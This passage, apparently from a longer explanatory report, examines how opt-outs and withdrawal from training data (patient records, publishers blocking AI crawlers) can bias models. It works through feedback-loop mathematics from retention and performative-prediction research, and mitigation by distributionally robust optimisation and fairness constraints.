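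Recruiting more patients from the affected group would therefore be a poor first remedy, because the hospital could adjust the threshold without retraining the model. Withdrawal still matters, since choosing a threshold for a group requires records from that group with known outcomes. A hospital whose harbour patients have left might have a model that ranks them well but no way to tell where to set the threshold.

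Wrong records can also do more harm than absent ones. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) grouped mammograms by scanner manufacturer and deliberately mislabelled the breast density of some. When the errors affected the larger group, the model correctly identified 90% of that group's dense breasts if the researchers set the threshold with accurate labels, but only 52% if those labels were wrong too. A patient who hides a drinking problem from a doctor creates this sort of error, and checking the group's share of the data won't reveal it because the patient is still counted.

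A good score for a small group does not prove that the data are adequate either. In *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a model of long-term opioid use after surgery, built on the Michigan Genomics Initiative. Black patients were under 5% of the sample, yet the AUC was 0.93 for them and 0.86 for white patients. When the researchers compared Black patients with white patients of similar age, health and pain, the AUC for white patients rose to 0.88 or 0.89 and the difference was no longer significant.

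The Black patients in the sample varied more in health, and a model can more easily rank a mix of very healthy and very sick people than a group of similar people. The AUC therefore depended partly on who was in the sample. Because the biobank enrolled an unusual selection of Black patients, the same model might have a different AUC on those who never joined.

### Missing not at random

If a random third of harbour patients opt out, developers can count each remaining harbour record one and a half times. This gives the right average, but with less certainty. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* warns that repeating records adds no independent patients and can lead a model to memorise quirks of the few patients in its data.

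Reweighting also works if the chance of leaving depends only on something developers know about everyone. If young people leave more often, developers can give the remaining young people more weight.

The method fails when the chance of leaving depends on the missing information itself. Statisticians call such data missing not at random. Suppose 3,000 of the 15,000 harbour patients have kidney disease, and half of them opt out because they have had the most contact with the clinics and the most bad experiences. Of the 12,000 without the disease, 3,500 opt out.

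| | All harbour patients | Those who stay | Those who stay, each counted 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| With kidney disease | 3,000 | 1,500 | 2,250 |
| Without | 12,000 | 8,500 | 12,750 |
| Total | 15,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Disease rate | 20% | 15% | 15% |

Reweighting restores the group's share but leaves its disease rate at 15% instead of 20%. A model trained on these records would underestimate the risk for harbour patients, and a test on the same records would not reveal the error. The correct weights would be 2 for patients with the disease and about 1.4 for the rest. To calculate them, developers would have to know how many of the patients who withdrew had the disease. The clinics hold that information for the patients' care, but the patients have asked them not to use it for research.

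Opt-outs can distort the links between conditions that models rely on, as well as rates. Tazare and colleagues simulated 10 million people, of whom 10% had anxiety and 1% a rare cancer, with no connection between the two. The odds ratio was almost exactly 1. If only one condition affected people's chance of opting out, the estimate stayed correct but became less precise. If both did, a false link could appear.

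The size and direction of the false link depend on how many of the people with both conditions stay in the data. The odds ratio in the remaining data is the true one multiplied by a factor. That factor is the fraction who stay among people with both conditions times the fraction who stay among people with neither, divided by the product of the same fractions for people with anxiety only and people with cancer only. The following example uses invented opt-out rates.

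| Neither condition | Anxiety only | Cancer only | Both | Apparent odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.94 |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 14.7% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.06 |

The same conditions could make anxiety look protective, irrelevant or dangerous. In a dataset this large, chance would move the estimate by only about 0.02 in either direction, so a false protective or dangerous link would look like a solid finding, and a model trained on the records would use it. Tazare and colleagues conclude that researchers probably can't correct for this, because choosing realistic assumptions would require data from the people who opted out.

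### Whether opt-outs have damaged English research

Tazare and colleagues also calculated the simpler effect of having fewer records. Their hypothetical study follows 10 million adults for a year to see whether the rate of a rare cancer has risen from 1 case per 100,000 people to 1.22. With complete data, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do.

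medConfidential objects that arguments of this kind are always hypothetical, and that the best evidence is that opt-outs have no material effect. It says that officials running England's Cancer Registry predicted that the national opt-out would ruin their dataset, which did not happen. It also points to the pandemic GP data, which left out patients with a Type 1 opt-out. If those gaps had harmed patients, the group argues, researchers would have publicised it. Even NHS England, which used the data to help decide who got booster vaccines, argues that the Type 1 opt-outs had no effect.

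The campaigners have a point about size, since Type 1 opt-outs cover only 3.3% of patients. Under the square-root rule, losing their data would raise avoidable error by about 1.7%, too little for most researchers to notice. Tazare and colleagues themselves cite studies finding that the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a large GP research database that excludes people who have opted out, remained broadly representative of the British population by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation up to May 2021.

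But those studies predate the surge of June 2021, and matching the population on four characteristics doesn't show that the people who left were as healthy as those who stayed. The lack of complaints isn't strong evidence either, because a researcher who finds a false link between anxiety and cancer has no reason to suspect opt-outs and can't recover the missing records to check. medConfidential says that projects which look for damage and find none rarely publish the result, but it doesn't name any such projects.

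Simple arithmetic can put bounds on the hidden bias. Suppose 10% of the patients remaining in a dataset have some disease. If 5.6% of patients have opted out, the true rate is between 9.4% (if none of the missing patients have the disease) and 15% (if all of them do). If the missing patients were twice as likely to have it as the rest, the true rate would be 10.6%. In an opt-in programme where 8.5% of those invited enrol, the same assumption would give a true rate of 19.2%, and the bounds would be about 1% and 92%.

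English opt-outs therefore can't distort a national estimate of a common disease very much, whereas unexplained absence from an opt-in biobank can. The same opt-outs could distort an estimate of a rare disease more, and a model built for one area could lose far more of its data. In Oldham, the opt-out rate was 11.35% by the end of June 2021.

### Publishers' opt-outs and language models

Researchers have measured the effect of real opt-outs on language models by training models with and without the missing data. Website owners can list the automated crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt, and many now block those that collect text for AI. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a large collection of educational web text and removed every site that had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, which cut the text by 8%.

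Fan and colleagues then trained one model on each version. Across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the one trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8%. Removing another 1,158 news publishers gave an average of 42.6%. They think other sites filled the gap, and they found passages from blocked sites republished elsewhere. Scores fell on questions about information in tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead a model.

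Medicine was the main exception. Starting from a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of permitted text, the researchers continued training with and without the blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and scientific claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. These gains are modest, and some may be noise, since the model trained without the medical sites scored five points higher on one of the general tests. In a version of the experiment with much less training, including the sites did not improve the biomedical score. The models were also small, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, and a larger one might make more use of specialist text.

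Withdrawing articles is only loosely comparable to patients opting out, because the articles often exist in other copies. A harbour patient's blood tests have no republished copies, so if the patient opts out, the closest substitute is another harbour patient's record.

Publishers who opt out are not a random sample either. The sites that accounted for the most removed documents mainly covered news, science and health. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined a broader range of websites and found an opt-out on only 1.33% of those it could reach. If that share is roughly typical, the 8% loss of text came from a few large sites.

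The publishers who withdraw also do not seem to belong to the groups that language models serve worst. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, describes removing all text from any site that had blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers, including text collected before the block. English lost a larger share of its text than the other languages did, so the opt-outs slightly increased the share of the data in languages with less text.

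## Working out whether a small gap grows or fades

Experiments that train a model with and without certain records measure the effect of only one round of withdrawal. A feedback loop also requires the extra errors to drive out more people, whose absence causes further errors. If each 1% shortfall in a group's data leads to a 1.1% shortfall after the next retraining, the gap keeps growing. If it leads to a 0.7% shortfall, the gap has nearly gone after ten rounds.

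Researchers have worked out the mathematics that separates these cases, mostly for invented populations. An investigator can use it to decide which quantities to measure, but not to find their values.

### Retention and arrivals

Hashimoto and colleagues model a service that retrains on its users' data every round. The expected size of each group follows one rule:

next size = current size × retention + arrivals

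Retention is the fraction of the group that stays each round, and it falls as the group's loss (a measure of how wrong the model is for them) rises. Arrivals are a fixed number of newcomers each round. A group that keeps half its members and gains 1,000 newcomers a round holds steady at 2,000, because 1,000 people leave and 1,000 join. A set of group sizes that stays the same from one round to the next is called a fixed point.

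A fixed point is only useful as a prediction if it is stable. To test this, one moves the group sizes slightly away from the fixed point, applies the rule once, and checks whether the deviation has grown or shrunk. With several groups, a change in one affects the others, so the test looks for the combination of deviations that grows most or shrinks least. The fixed point is stable if that combination shrinks.

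### Two groups and one estimate

The paper's smallest example has two groups of users. Everyone in one group has the value −1, and everyone in the other has the value +1. The service can't tell the groups apart, so it has to give everyone the same estimate. A user's loss is the squared distance between the estimate and their own value, and the estimate with the lowest average loss is the mean. If the groups are equal in size, the mean is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1, which is a fair fixed point.

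Now let *d* be the gap between the groups' shares, so *d* = 0.02 if they hold 51% and 49%. The mean moves towards the larger group, to *d*. The larger group's loss becomes (1 − *d*)², or about 1 − 2*d*, and the smaller group's becomes about 1 + 2*d*.

Suppose retention is e^(−*c* × loss), where *c* measures how strongly people react to errors. Hashimoto and colleagues use *c* = 1, and varying it shows when the gap grows. At the fair point a fraction e^(−*c*) of each group stays. With a small gap, the fractions are

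- larger group: e^(−*c*)(1 + 2*cd*)
- smaller group: e^(−*c*)(1 − 2*cd*)

If *S* is the size at which each group holds steady, the larger group now has *S*(1 + *d*) members. After one round it has *S*(1 + *d*) × e^(−*c*)(1 + 2*cd*) plus arrivals. Multiplying this out and ignoring the tiny *d*² term gives

*S*e^(−*c*) + arrivals + *S*e^(−*c*)(1 + 2*c*)*d*

The first two terms add up to *S*, by the definition of a fixed point, so the last term is the new deviation. The old deviation was *Sd*, so each round multiplies the gap by **e^(−*c*)(1 + 2*c*)**.

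With 1,000 newcomers per group each round, the numbers look like this:

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady size of each group | 1,582 | 1,157 |
| Sizes after a 1% push | 1,598 and 1,566 | 1,168 and 1,145 |
| Members who stay | 600 and 565 | 165 and 149 |
| Sizes next round | 1,600 and 1,565 | 1,165 and 1,149 |
| Gap before and after | 32, then 35 | 23, then 16 |
| Multiplier | 1.10 | 0.68 |

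Over ten rounds, a two-point gap would grow to about 5.4 points at *c* = 1 and shrink to 0.04 points at *c* = 2. The threshold between growth and shrinkage is near *c* = 1.26.

The system is more stable when people react more strongly to errors, because more of them are replaced each round. At *c* = 2, 86% of each group leaves every round and equal numbers of newcomers replace them, so little of the old gap between the groups survives. At *c* = 1, 63% leave, and enough of the gap survives for the tilted estimate to enlarge it. A stable service isn't necessarily a good one, and one that loses 86% of its users every round is presumably terrible.

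The paper's general condition for equal groups gives the same answer. The fair point is stable when the steadying effect of arrivals on group sizes is larger than the effect of a shift in the mix on the groups' losses. In this example, the effect on losses is 4. The effect of arrivals is 3.4 at *c* = 1, so the fair point is unstable, and 6.4 at *c* = 2, so it is stable.

Squared loss makes it easier for the fair point to be stable. If loss is instead the absolute difference between the estimate and the user's value, the best estimate is the median, which jumps to the larger group's value as soon as that group has one extra member. With this loss, no retention function can make the fair point stable.

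Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier for two equally large groups, where the best straight-line rule for one group was right only half the time for the other. The simulation started with a rule that worked well for both. Chance differences in group size then skewed the model, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds. That many rounds would take a company less than a year if it retrained nightly, but 25 years if it retrained monthly.

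### Groups that start out smaller

Excluded groups rarely make up half the users. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) apply the same rule of retention plus arrivals to two groups of any size, and prove that under certain conditions a gap never reverses.

The theorem's main condition, called monotonicity, is that the trained model retains more of group A and less of group B whenever A's share is larger. The groups must also start in proportion to their arrivals, and both must be growing at first, which is automatic for a service that starts nearly empty. Under these conditions, if A's retention rate is lower than B's in the first round, A's share and retention rate fall in every later round, while B's retention rate rises. If the two retention rates start equal, the shares and retention rates stay the same.

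The theorem shows the direction of change but not its size. Suppose *c* = 2 in the two-value example, and the groups supply 51% and 49% of newcomers. The smaller group's share of users falls every round, as the theorem implies, but levels off at about 47.3%.

If the smaller group supplies less than about 45% of newcomers, however, the same calculation has no such stable point, and the group's share falls towards zero. As the estimate approaches the larger group's value, that group's loss approaches zero and its members stop leaving, so it grows without limit. The smaller group eventually consists almost entirely of its latest arrivals. Real users also leave for reasons unrelated to errors, so the smaller group would probably settle at a low share instead of vanishing. Still, a calculation that assumes equal groups can be reassuring when a 15% minority is actually faring badly.

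Zhang and colleagues prove that the monotonicity condition holds in a natural case, where each group's retention depends on the same loss that the developers train the model to minimise, and that loss changes whenever the groups' shares do. They also allow for people who respond to perceived mistreatment instead of accuracy. But if people withdraw because they fear how their data will be used, losing their records doesn't add to that fear, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one round of withdrawals to cause another.

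### Patients who stay in care

The two-value example needs adapting for patients who opt out of research but stay in care, and the result depends on how long an opt-out lasts.

Suppose everyone decides afresh before each retraining. Both groups always have *N* patients, and the numbers who consent are *N*e^(−*c*)(1 + 2*cd*) and *N*e^(−*c*)(1 − 2*cd*). These expressions don't depend on the sizes of the old data pool, so only the tilt of the model carries over from one round to the next. The new gap is 2*cd*, so the multiplier is **2*c***.

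If 95% of patients consent at the fair point, then e^(−*c*) = 0.95 and *c* is about 0.05. The multiplier is then about 0.10, so each round shrinks the gap to about a tenth of its size. The gap grows only if *c* is above 0.5, which means a consent rate below about 61%.

But the gap may not grow even if the consent rate is below 61%, because people also refuse for reasons unrelated to the model. If only a fraction *a* of patients would consent even to a perfect model, both groups' numbers are multiplied by *a*, which cancels out of the gap. A 95% consent rate limits how large *c* can be, since at most 5% of people can be refusing because of errors. We can infer almost nothing about *c* from the 8.5% enrolment rate in South Carolina.

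If instead every opt-out is permanent and nobody new joins, the groups' records become *S*(1 + *d*)e^(−*c*)(1 + 2*cd*) and *S*(1 − *d*)e^(−*c*)(1 − 2*cd*). The shared factor e^(−*c*) cancels when the shares are calculated, and the multiplier is **1 + 2*c***. This is above 1 for any positive *c*, so the gap always grows. At *c* = 0.05 it doubles in about seven rounds, by which time the pool has lost 30% of its records.

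| Who supplies data next round | Multiplier | *c* = 0.05 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members who stay, plus equal numbers of newcomers | e^(−*c*)(1 + 2*c*) | 1.05 | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| Everyone who consents afresh | 2*c* | 0.10 | 2 | 4 |
| Only those who have never opted out | 1 + 2*c* | 1.10 | 3 | 5 |

The English opt-outs fall between these cases. An opt-out lasts until the patient reverses it, but babies and new arrivals enter the data by default, and the dead eventually leave it. If a fraction *m* of patients leave the register each round for ordinary reasons such as death, and newcomers replace them, the multiplier is (1 − *m*)e^(−*c*)(1 + 2*c*). For small values this is roughly 1 − *m* + *c*, so in this example a gap fades when ordinary turnover removes people faster than the model's errors do.

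The English opt-out rate rose by only 0.23 percentage points between November 2021 and May 2026. If errors had caused all of that rise, *c* would be about 0.0005 a year, and ordinary turnover of a few per cent would far exceed it. The rate is a net figure that misses people who opted out and then died, but the true flow of opt-outs would have to be many times larger to change this conclusion.

These calculations illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate its size for any real database. The groups are equal, the loss is invented, and the value of *c* for a health dataset is unknown.

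### Models that are stable on the data they produce

Computer scientists have a more general theory of models that change the data they later learn from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. They write θ for a model and D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use. Two kinds of model then matter:

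- A performatively stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining returns the same model.
- A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when every candidate is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Let *x* be +1 or −1, and let the chance of heads be ½ + 0.2*x* + 0.2θ*x*, where the last term is the effect of the prediction. The model predicts ½ + θ*x*. Starting from θ = 0.2, repeated retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at the stable value of 0.25. The optimal value is higher, at 0.33, because a more extreme prediction pushes the coin further towards one side, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. "Optimal" here means best for the predictor, not necessarily for the person paying the interest.

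Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if three numbers have the right relationship. The sensitivity ε is the furthest the data can move for each unit of change in the model. They measure this by how much probability has to move and how far, as if it were earth. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and the strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. If

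ε < γ/β

then retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance from it by at most εβ/γ. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts ½ or more and 1 if it predicts less, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever.

The case of fresh consent fits this theory exactly. A small shift in the estimate moves the gap in the data by 2*c* times as much, so ε = 2*c*. Squared loss has β = γ = 2, so the condition becomes 2*c* < 1, the same threshold as before.

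Above the threshold, retraining can still settle on a different model that is stable in the sense that further retraining doesn't change it. At *c* = 1, 98% of the data ends up coming from one group and 2% from the other. Nearly everyone in the favoured group consents, because the model is almost perfect for them, and about 2% of the other group do.

A stable model can also be the worst one possible. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model, when each is measured on the data it produces, and in some of these cases ordinary retraining converges to it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why a developer might not notice. A developer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it and getting the same model back, but confirming that it is optimal would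 require knowing how people would react to every alternative.

The original theory assumes that a given model always produces the same data, whenever the developer deploys it. This is reasonable if people are asked for consent afresh each time, but not if opt-outs are permanent, because the data then also depend on who left in earlier retrainings. Later versions let the new data depend on the current data as well as the model, and need a stricter condition to guarantee convergence, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. For squared loss, this halves the permitted sensitivity.

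### Better averages from a smaller group

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the version with memory to show what a stable model can do to a minority. In its example, everyone in group A has the value 1 and everyone in group B has the value 0. A starts with 70% of the users and B with 30%, and the model gives everybody the same estimate. Each round, A's share rises by a tenth of the amount by which B's loss exceeds A's.

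If *p* is A's share, the best estimate is *p*. A's loss is then (1 − *p*)² and B's is *p*². B's loss minus A's is 2*p* − 1, which is also the gap between their shares. The gap in shares therefore grows by a fifth each round until B has left. The average loss over the remaining users is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*).

| Round | B's share of users | B's loss | Average loss, remaining users | Average loss, original population |
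|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 9% | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 6 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0.30 |

The last column keeps the groups weighted 70 to 30, as if no one had withdrawn. It rises by more than 40%, while the figure a company would normally calculate falls to zero.

This arithmetic explains the observation in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that accuracy can improve as a badly served group shrinks. A developer who knows the make-up of the original population can check for this effect with little extra work by continuing to weight the results by that make-up, as long as enough members of each group are left to test.

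### A shared model, and errors that people can see

In these examples, the model has to give the same estimate to people who need different ones. Most real models can use other information to treat people differently, and they often learn about one group from another, as the chest X-ray model tested by Alloula and colleagues did. If a group's share has no effect on its loss, its members have no new reason to leave. A gap that arose for some other reason then fades as people come and go, or stays the same if opt-outs are permanent and nobody joins.

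The square-root rule gives a rough idea of how sensitive to errors people would have to be for a real loop to grow. In the earlier illustration, a model has a 15% error rate on a group, and 10 of those points are unavoidable. If the group loses 1% of its records, its error rises by about 0.025 points. Under fresh consent, the gap would grow only if that rise drove away more than another 1% of the group. This would mean that one extra percentage point of error made about a third of the group withdraw, which seems implausible when most patients never see the model's mistakes.

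When opt-outs are permanent, a much weaker reaction to errors is enough to make the gap grow. If 5% of the group's records leave the data each round and newcomers replace them, the gap grows once an extra point of error makes about 2% more of the group opt out each round. A reaction of that size is far more plausible, at least where people can see the errors. How long a refusal lasts may therefore matter more than how angry people are.

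Both calculations depend on people reacting to a model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a user of a medical diagnosis system stays if it classifies them correctly, but this is doubtful in a hospital, where patients rarely see its errors. The assumption fits speech recognition much better.

### More than one provider

Hashimoto and colleagues don't model where people go when they leave. Those who leave often go to a competitor, which changes the outcome in the two-value example. If one provider estimates −1 and another estimates +1, every user can have a loss of zero.

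In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study a general case in which groups shift towards whichever provider serves them better, and each provider adjusts its model to the users it has. They prove that the total loss over all groups never rises, and that lasting arrangements are almost always segmented, meaning that each group uses a single provider. A group can stay split between providers only if they are equally good and already ideal for it, and a slight change in circumstances would upset that balance.

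Small groups can do better in such a market than with one provider, but the result applies only to the total loss, not to each group's loss. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups, starting with two providers and repeatedly splitting one of them. The total loss fell with each split, but some groups' losses rose. Even when the total is as low as possible, a tiny group can have an arbitrarily high loss, because no provider gains much by serving a group too small to affect the total.

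Competition can also make predictors specialise in some users and get worse for the population as a whole, as Ginart, Zhang and Kwon (2020) found in *Competing AI*. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, call this the overspecialisation trap. A provider never observes the users it serves badly, so it cannot improve for them. Ginart and colleagues also found that either too few or too many competitors can lower overall quality.

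In their model, each user picks a habitual provider with probability τ and otherwise picks the most accurate one. They prove that if τ is at least one half, there are markets in which some provider's model becomes arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though a good model for everyone exists. Experiments with other values of τ produced similar behaviour. Having habitual users therefore doesn't protect a provider from this outcome, because they are the only users it learns from.

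These results offer the harbour patients limited reassurance, because few people choose a hospital for the accuracy of its kidney model, and a community near the docks may have only one hospital within reach. Dean and colleagues represent opting out as a move to a "null learner", a provider that never changes. That is a reasonable description of someone who deletes an app, but not of a patient who opts out of research and stays in care.

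### Learning about people who have not joined

A provider could also break the loop by learning about people who don't use its service. Narang and colleagues let providers send questions about unfamiliar users to competitors' models and train on the answers as if they were real data. A company might, for example, open an account with a rival and record its recommendations. In experiments on film ratings, American census data and product reviews, standard training left some models with poor accuracy, and this probing closed the gap.

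The guarantee holds only if there is a good source to copy, such as a known market leader or a majority of competitors that do well across the whole population. Probing could help a hospital with few harbour patients if another hospital has many and its model works well for them. It would do little if the community has withdrawn from every hospital's data, because all the models would then be weak on the same patients.

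In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how much a developer can learn about potential users from a model trained on existing ones when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users behave as the model predicted, which makes it look accurate, while the wider population does the opposite.

Rodemann and colleagues' bounds on this error depend partly on the fraction of the sample that responds to the predictions, such as drivers who change route after a traffic forecast. The more a model changes people's behaviour, the less its developer can reliably learn about them. They illustrate this trade-off with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, in a setting where officials might use predictions to decide who gets job training. They also find that retraining on a sample that has already reacted can improve the bounds.

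The bounds assume that the first sample is a random draw from the population and that reactions come only afterwards. A dataset with consent bias violates that assumption from the start. If half of the harbour patients with kidney disease refused at the outset, the bounds can't be used to judge how wrong the model might be for them.

### Evidence from systems in use

No published study seems to have followed the whole loop in a deployed system, from errors to withdrawal to a worse model and then to more withdrawal. The autocomplete study by Hashimoto and colleagues simulated repeated rounds, and the work on competing providers also relies on simulations, some built on real data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes a "sampling feedback loop" in which a population shrinks in the training data and, at the extreme, disappears, but naming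 this mechanism doesn't establish how often it happens.

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) explain in *Simulating Eutopia* why observations are scarce in lending. A typical credit dataset is a snapshot taken under one acceptance rule, so it can't show how applicants would respond to a different rule. Measuring long-term harm in a live system would mean using rules that the lender expects to harm a protected group, which is hard to defend ethically or under fair-lending law.

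Palit and colleagues built a simulator in which repeatedly refused groups gradually stop applying. In some runs, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women slowly dropped out of the applicant pool. The simulator has a rule linking past decisions to future applications, so these runs show where such behaviour would lead but are not evidence that real borrowers behave that way.

The link from missing data to worse service has more direct support. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) examined a hospital model after an update that added laboratory results. The model was set to flag the top 20% of visits. Among patients who needed admission but had no laboratory results, the share it flagged fell by 72–80% in all five racial groups, while the share rose in every group for patients who had results. Among Medicaid patients who needed admission but had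 no results, the share fell from 6.3% to 0.7%.

Most of this harm came from patients with laboratory results moving past patients without them on the alert list, not from the model learning less about anyone. It happened even when the researchers froze the original model and only added a term for the results. Patients without results kept their order relative to one another, but only 7.3% of those who were admitted were then caught. Changing the model helped, but changing how the alert list was drawn up closed the gap. An investigator who looked only for a shrinking share of the training data would miss this harm, because a limited list can disadvantage people with missing data in a single update.

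## Choosing a training method that protects small groups

Developers who find or suspect a loop can change how they train the model. Ordinary training lets a small group's errors rise whenever that lowers the average error. To limit this, developers can give more weight to people with high losses, require some measure of treatment to be equal across groups, or collect more of the records the model lacks. Which of these will work depends on whether they know who belongs to which group, and on whether people are leaving because of errors.

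### The worst nearby mixture

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) judges a model by its loss on the least favourable mixture of people that is still fairly close to the mixture in the data. Hashimoto and colleagues adopted it because a company often can't tell which users belong to which group. With DRO, it only has to decide how small a group it wants to protect. The method has four steps:

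1. Start from the training data, with the same weight on every record.
2. Consider every set of weights within a fixed distance (the radius) of that starting point. To measure the distance, divide each record's new weight by its old one, subtract 1, square the result and average over all the records.
3. For a given model, find the set of weights that gives the highest average loss.
4. Choose the model for which that highest loss is lowest.

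Suppose the service again gives all users a single estimate, their values are −1 or +1, and the loss is squared distance, but 90% of the users now have the value −1.

| Radius | Most weight the minority can get | Estimate | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.44 | 30% | −0.4 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.52 |
| 1.78 or more | 50% or more | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

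A radius of 0 allows no reweighting, so it gives ordinary training. As the radius grows, the estimate moves towards the minority until both groups have the same loss, and then it stays there. The average loss nearly triples along the way, because one estimate can't suit both groups and the majority's loss rises as the minority's falls. The increase can be much smaller if the model has other information that lets it treat people differently.

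### Setting the radius and the threshold

The radius has to be large enough to reach the mixture that contains only the small group. Suppose the group makes up a fraction α of the records and doesn't overlap with the others. Moving all the weight onto it multiplies its members' weights by 1/α and everyone else's by 0. The average squared change is then

α(1/α − 1)² + (1 − α) = 1/α − 1

For a 10% group, this is 9. If the groups overlap, the mixture is closer, so 1/α − 1 is always enough.

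The proof in the paper gives a larger figure, (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for a 10% group. That radius is safe but larger than necessary, because the proof treats every record as if its weight had changed by the largest factor. A radius of 81 is enough to protect a group of 1.2%, so developers who used it for a 10% group would in effect be guarding against high losses in any 1.2% of the records, even if those records all came from the majority. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) reports that DRO loses accuracy as the assumed group gets smaller and the radius grows, to the point of being impractical on a large set of celebrity photographs.

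Searching through every possible set of weights would be slow. A standard result, the dual form, replaces the search with the choice of one number, a loss threshold η. The worst-case loss is the lowest value, over all choices of η, of

C × √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η

The small plus sign means that negative values count as zero, so anyone whose loss is below η drops out of the calculation. The excess is squared, so a person 2 units above the threshold counts four times as much as a person 1 unit above it. With the distance defined as above, C is √(1 + radius), or about 3.2 for a radius of 9. The paper instead uses √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1), which is 12.8 for the same group. A larger C raises the best threshold, so training concentrates on fewer people.

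To set the threshold, developers pick a value of η, train the model to minimise the squared excess, calculate the formula, and repeat with other values until they find the lowest result. For simple models a quick search will find the best value, and for neural networks developers can tune η like any other setting. With any value of η, the formula gives an upper limit on the loss of every group of at least the assumed size, but a poor choice makes the limit less informative.

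The limit is tight when everyone in a group has about the same loss. It is loose when a group with a low average loss includes a few people with very high losses, and DRO may then focus training on that group even though it is already doing well.

### How DRO performed in simulation and with crowdworkers

In the simulated classifier whose accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 rounds of ordinary retraining, DRO kept accuracy at about 80%. The researchers had assumed a smallest group of 20%, which gave a threshold of 0.95. Accuracy for the minority was still 75% when it made up only 1% of users. The task suited DRO, though, because a single straight-line rule worked for both groups, and protecting the minority did little harm to the majority.

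Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that a group's share stays above a chosen minimum as long as the group's loss stays low enough in every round. For example, if no group keeps more than 90% of its members each round and a small group supplies 15% of newcomers, the small group's share stays above 10% as long as it keeps at least 85% of its members. They admit that the condition is hard to verify in practice, since doing so requires knowing how people react to errors.

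The autocomplete study tested DRO with people, using simple word-prediction models trained on 366,361 tweets. The researchers varied the share of tweets in African-American English from 10% to 90%, and trained each version once in the ordinary way and once with DRO. Fifty workers used each of the ten systems to retype tweets in African-American English, and another fifty retyped tweets in Standard-American English. For African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the proportion of workers who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard-American English.

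These results are encouraging, but they don't show that DRO keeps users, because nobody had the chance to leave. The researchers assigned the dialects, so many workers were probably retyping someone else's way of writing. The satisfaction score measured how happy workers were with the paid task as a whole, and the continued-use score measured whether they would want the suggestions for their own writing. The researchers found the minority's gain counterintuitive. Workers' comments suggested that people valued help with slang more than help with common words, so a lower training loss evidently doesn't guarantee a satisfied user.

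### Matching the rule to the reason for leaving

Developers who know each person's group can impose a fairness rule, which requires some quantity to be equal across groups. Zhang and colleagues show that such a rule protects a group's share only if it equalises whatever makes people leave.

Statistical parity, which requires a model to flag the same proportion of every group, fails this test when errors drive people away. Suppose 10% of majority patients and 30% of harbour patients have kidney disease, and a hospital can detect it perfectly. Under statistical parity, the most accurate rule would flag 10% of each group. That is exactly right for the majority but misses 20 in every 100 harbour patients, so if patients left because of errors, only harbour patients would leave.

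Equalised loss, which requires the same error rate in every group, works in this case. The groups then leave at the same rate, and each group's share of users settles at its share of newcomers. By contrast, with equal numbers of newcomers, a group that loses 20% of its members each round ends up half the size of one that loses 10%. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, equalised loss preserved the groups' shares, while statistical parity, equal false alarm rates and a single cut-off for everyone all led to one group dominating, even when the other group supplied more newcomers.

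Developers can equalise loss across groups by making the service worse for the majority. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses a stricter standard, which requires a method to narrow the gap between groups without leaving any group worse off than ordinary training would.

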